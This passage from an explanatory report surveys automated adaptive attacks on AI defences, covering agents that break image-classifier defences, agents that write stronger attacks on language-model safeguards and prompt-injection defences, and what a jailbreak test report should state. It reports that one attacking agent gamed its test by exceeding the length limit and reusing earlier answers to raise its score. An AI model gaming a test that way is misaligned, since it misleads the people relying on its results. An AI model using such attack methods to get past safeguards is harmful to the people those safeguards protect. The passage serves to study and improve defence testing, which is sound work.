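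Language models can also write new code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can break image defences on their own. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defended classifier. It has no limit on time or computing. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an attack as successful if it brings robust accuracy below half the accuracy on unaltered images.

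| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Such agents could ease the shortage of outside attackers that limited RobustML. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers typically do not regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more defences. An agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

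But many of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. In the first round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. The criterion for success can also miss serious overclaiming. DiffPure's robust accuracy in the latest re-evaluation is about 25 percentage points below its designers' claim, but DiffPure would still count as unbroken because that accuracy is just over half its accuracy on unaltered images.

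All these models are now old, and agents in 2026 have done much better at a related task. In *Claudini*, agents received a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models, all of which need the target's weights, and tried to write better ones within a fixed computing budget. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the best existing attack succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test requests and the best new one on 80%. Another test required attacks to make the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign output one fixed word. The best existing attack succeeded in 82% of 50 test cases and the best new one in all 50.

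Only the first of these results came from an attack developed against its target. The agents developed the attacks on Meta-SecAlign using three unrelated models, so the result shows they can write stronger general attacks, not that they adapted to the defence. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published methods. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should, as a minimum, withstand attacks of this kind. This would be stricter than running existing attacks with default settings, but it requires access to the weights.

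The agents also exploited the test. After one ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the length limit for the attack text and started each search from its previous best answer. Its score on the training example improved, but its attacks did no better on the test requests. A harness that uses automated attackers therefore has to enforce its limits in code and keep some test cases hidden.

Automated adaptation is already becoming a standard way to test defences against prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) extends AgentDojo with an attacker that adapts its injections to each of ten defences without seeing the model's weights. It found that tests with fixed attacks often overestimate how well defences work. By September 2026, *CoDeL* (2026) was using AutoDojo to test a new defence. It reported attack success rates of 8.1% against its own defence and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. The search by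 Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. The setups differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the automated attacker missed many attacks that would have worked.

An automated attacker can also add almost nothing to a standard test. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence, found *AutoDojo* with DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly more successful than AgentDojo's original attacks. The paper left this result out of its adaptive tests and explained why, which was better than presenting a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness.

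A test can keep adaptive results comparable by fixing the attacker's resources and letting the attacks vary. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to ten rounds of queries to refine an attack on each defence. The attacker cannot carry over what it learned from one web page or defence to another. These rules treat every defence alike, but real attackers can make more queries and remember what worked.

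Even with the same attackers and rules for every system, the overall ranking can depend on the choice of scenarios. Jain and colleagues used three models as both attackers and defenders. Across all scenarios, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later test with Opus as the only attacker, one scenario required the defender to protect a secret. Attacks succeeded 38 times out of 60 against Opus, 14 against GPT-5.4 and 12 against Gemini. In another scenario the order reversed, with 0 successes against Opus, 1 against GPT-5.4 and 47 against Gemini.

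Automation therefore makes adaptive testing cheaper and easier to repeat, but the automated attacker becomes a new fixed test that misses some attacks. If testers keep using the same attacker model, designers can fit their defences to it, and it will fall behind real attackers. If testers upgrade it, they have to retest earlier defences to compare them with new ones. An automated attacker also has to work through the harness, so it cannot find attacks that the interface excludes.

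### What a test report should state

Readers can judge how far a score applies if the report states seven things about the test. The table lists them, with the MLCommons benchmark as an example.

| What to state | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|
| Access: what the attacker can see and change | The attacker writes the prompt and sees the text of the reply, with no access to weights, system messages or internal states |
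| Turns: how long a conversation can last, and what the model remembers | One prompt and one reply |
| Budget: how many queries or attempts the attacker has, or how much computing | One submission to the tested system for each altered prompt |
| Adaptation: whether anyone designed or tuned attacks for the system | None intended. The attacks were already known, and any searches ran on other models, except that one of those models was also under test |
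| Routes: where the attacker's text can enter | The user's prompt only |
| Success criterion: what counts as success, who judges it and what the rate is a share of | The reply breaks a published safety standard, according to a group of automated judges. The rate is a share of replies |
| Exclusions: attacks that the threat model allows but the test could not run or score | One attack based on deceptive framing, which the judges could not score properly |

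The last row is short because the benchmark's threat model is narrow. Maple and colleagues list what it leaves out, including conversations, images, agents with tools, attempts to extract system messages, and changes to the model's weights or training data. A report should state these limits beside the exclusions. Otherwise, testers could shorten the list of exclusions by narrowing the threat model.

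It should also separate attacks the test could not run from those testers chose not to run. MLCommons used representative examples of known attacks and did not try to invent new ones. Its harness could have sent any other single prompt, so the missing prompts reflect how testers limited their search rather than a limit of the interface.

A statement like this is safe to publish because it describes the attacks without reproducing them. For the MLCommons benchmark, it would also remind readers that the results do not cover attackers who download and alter the systems' public weights.
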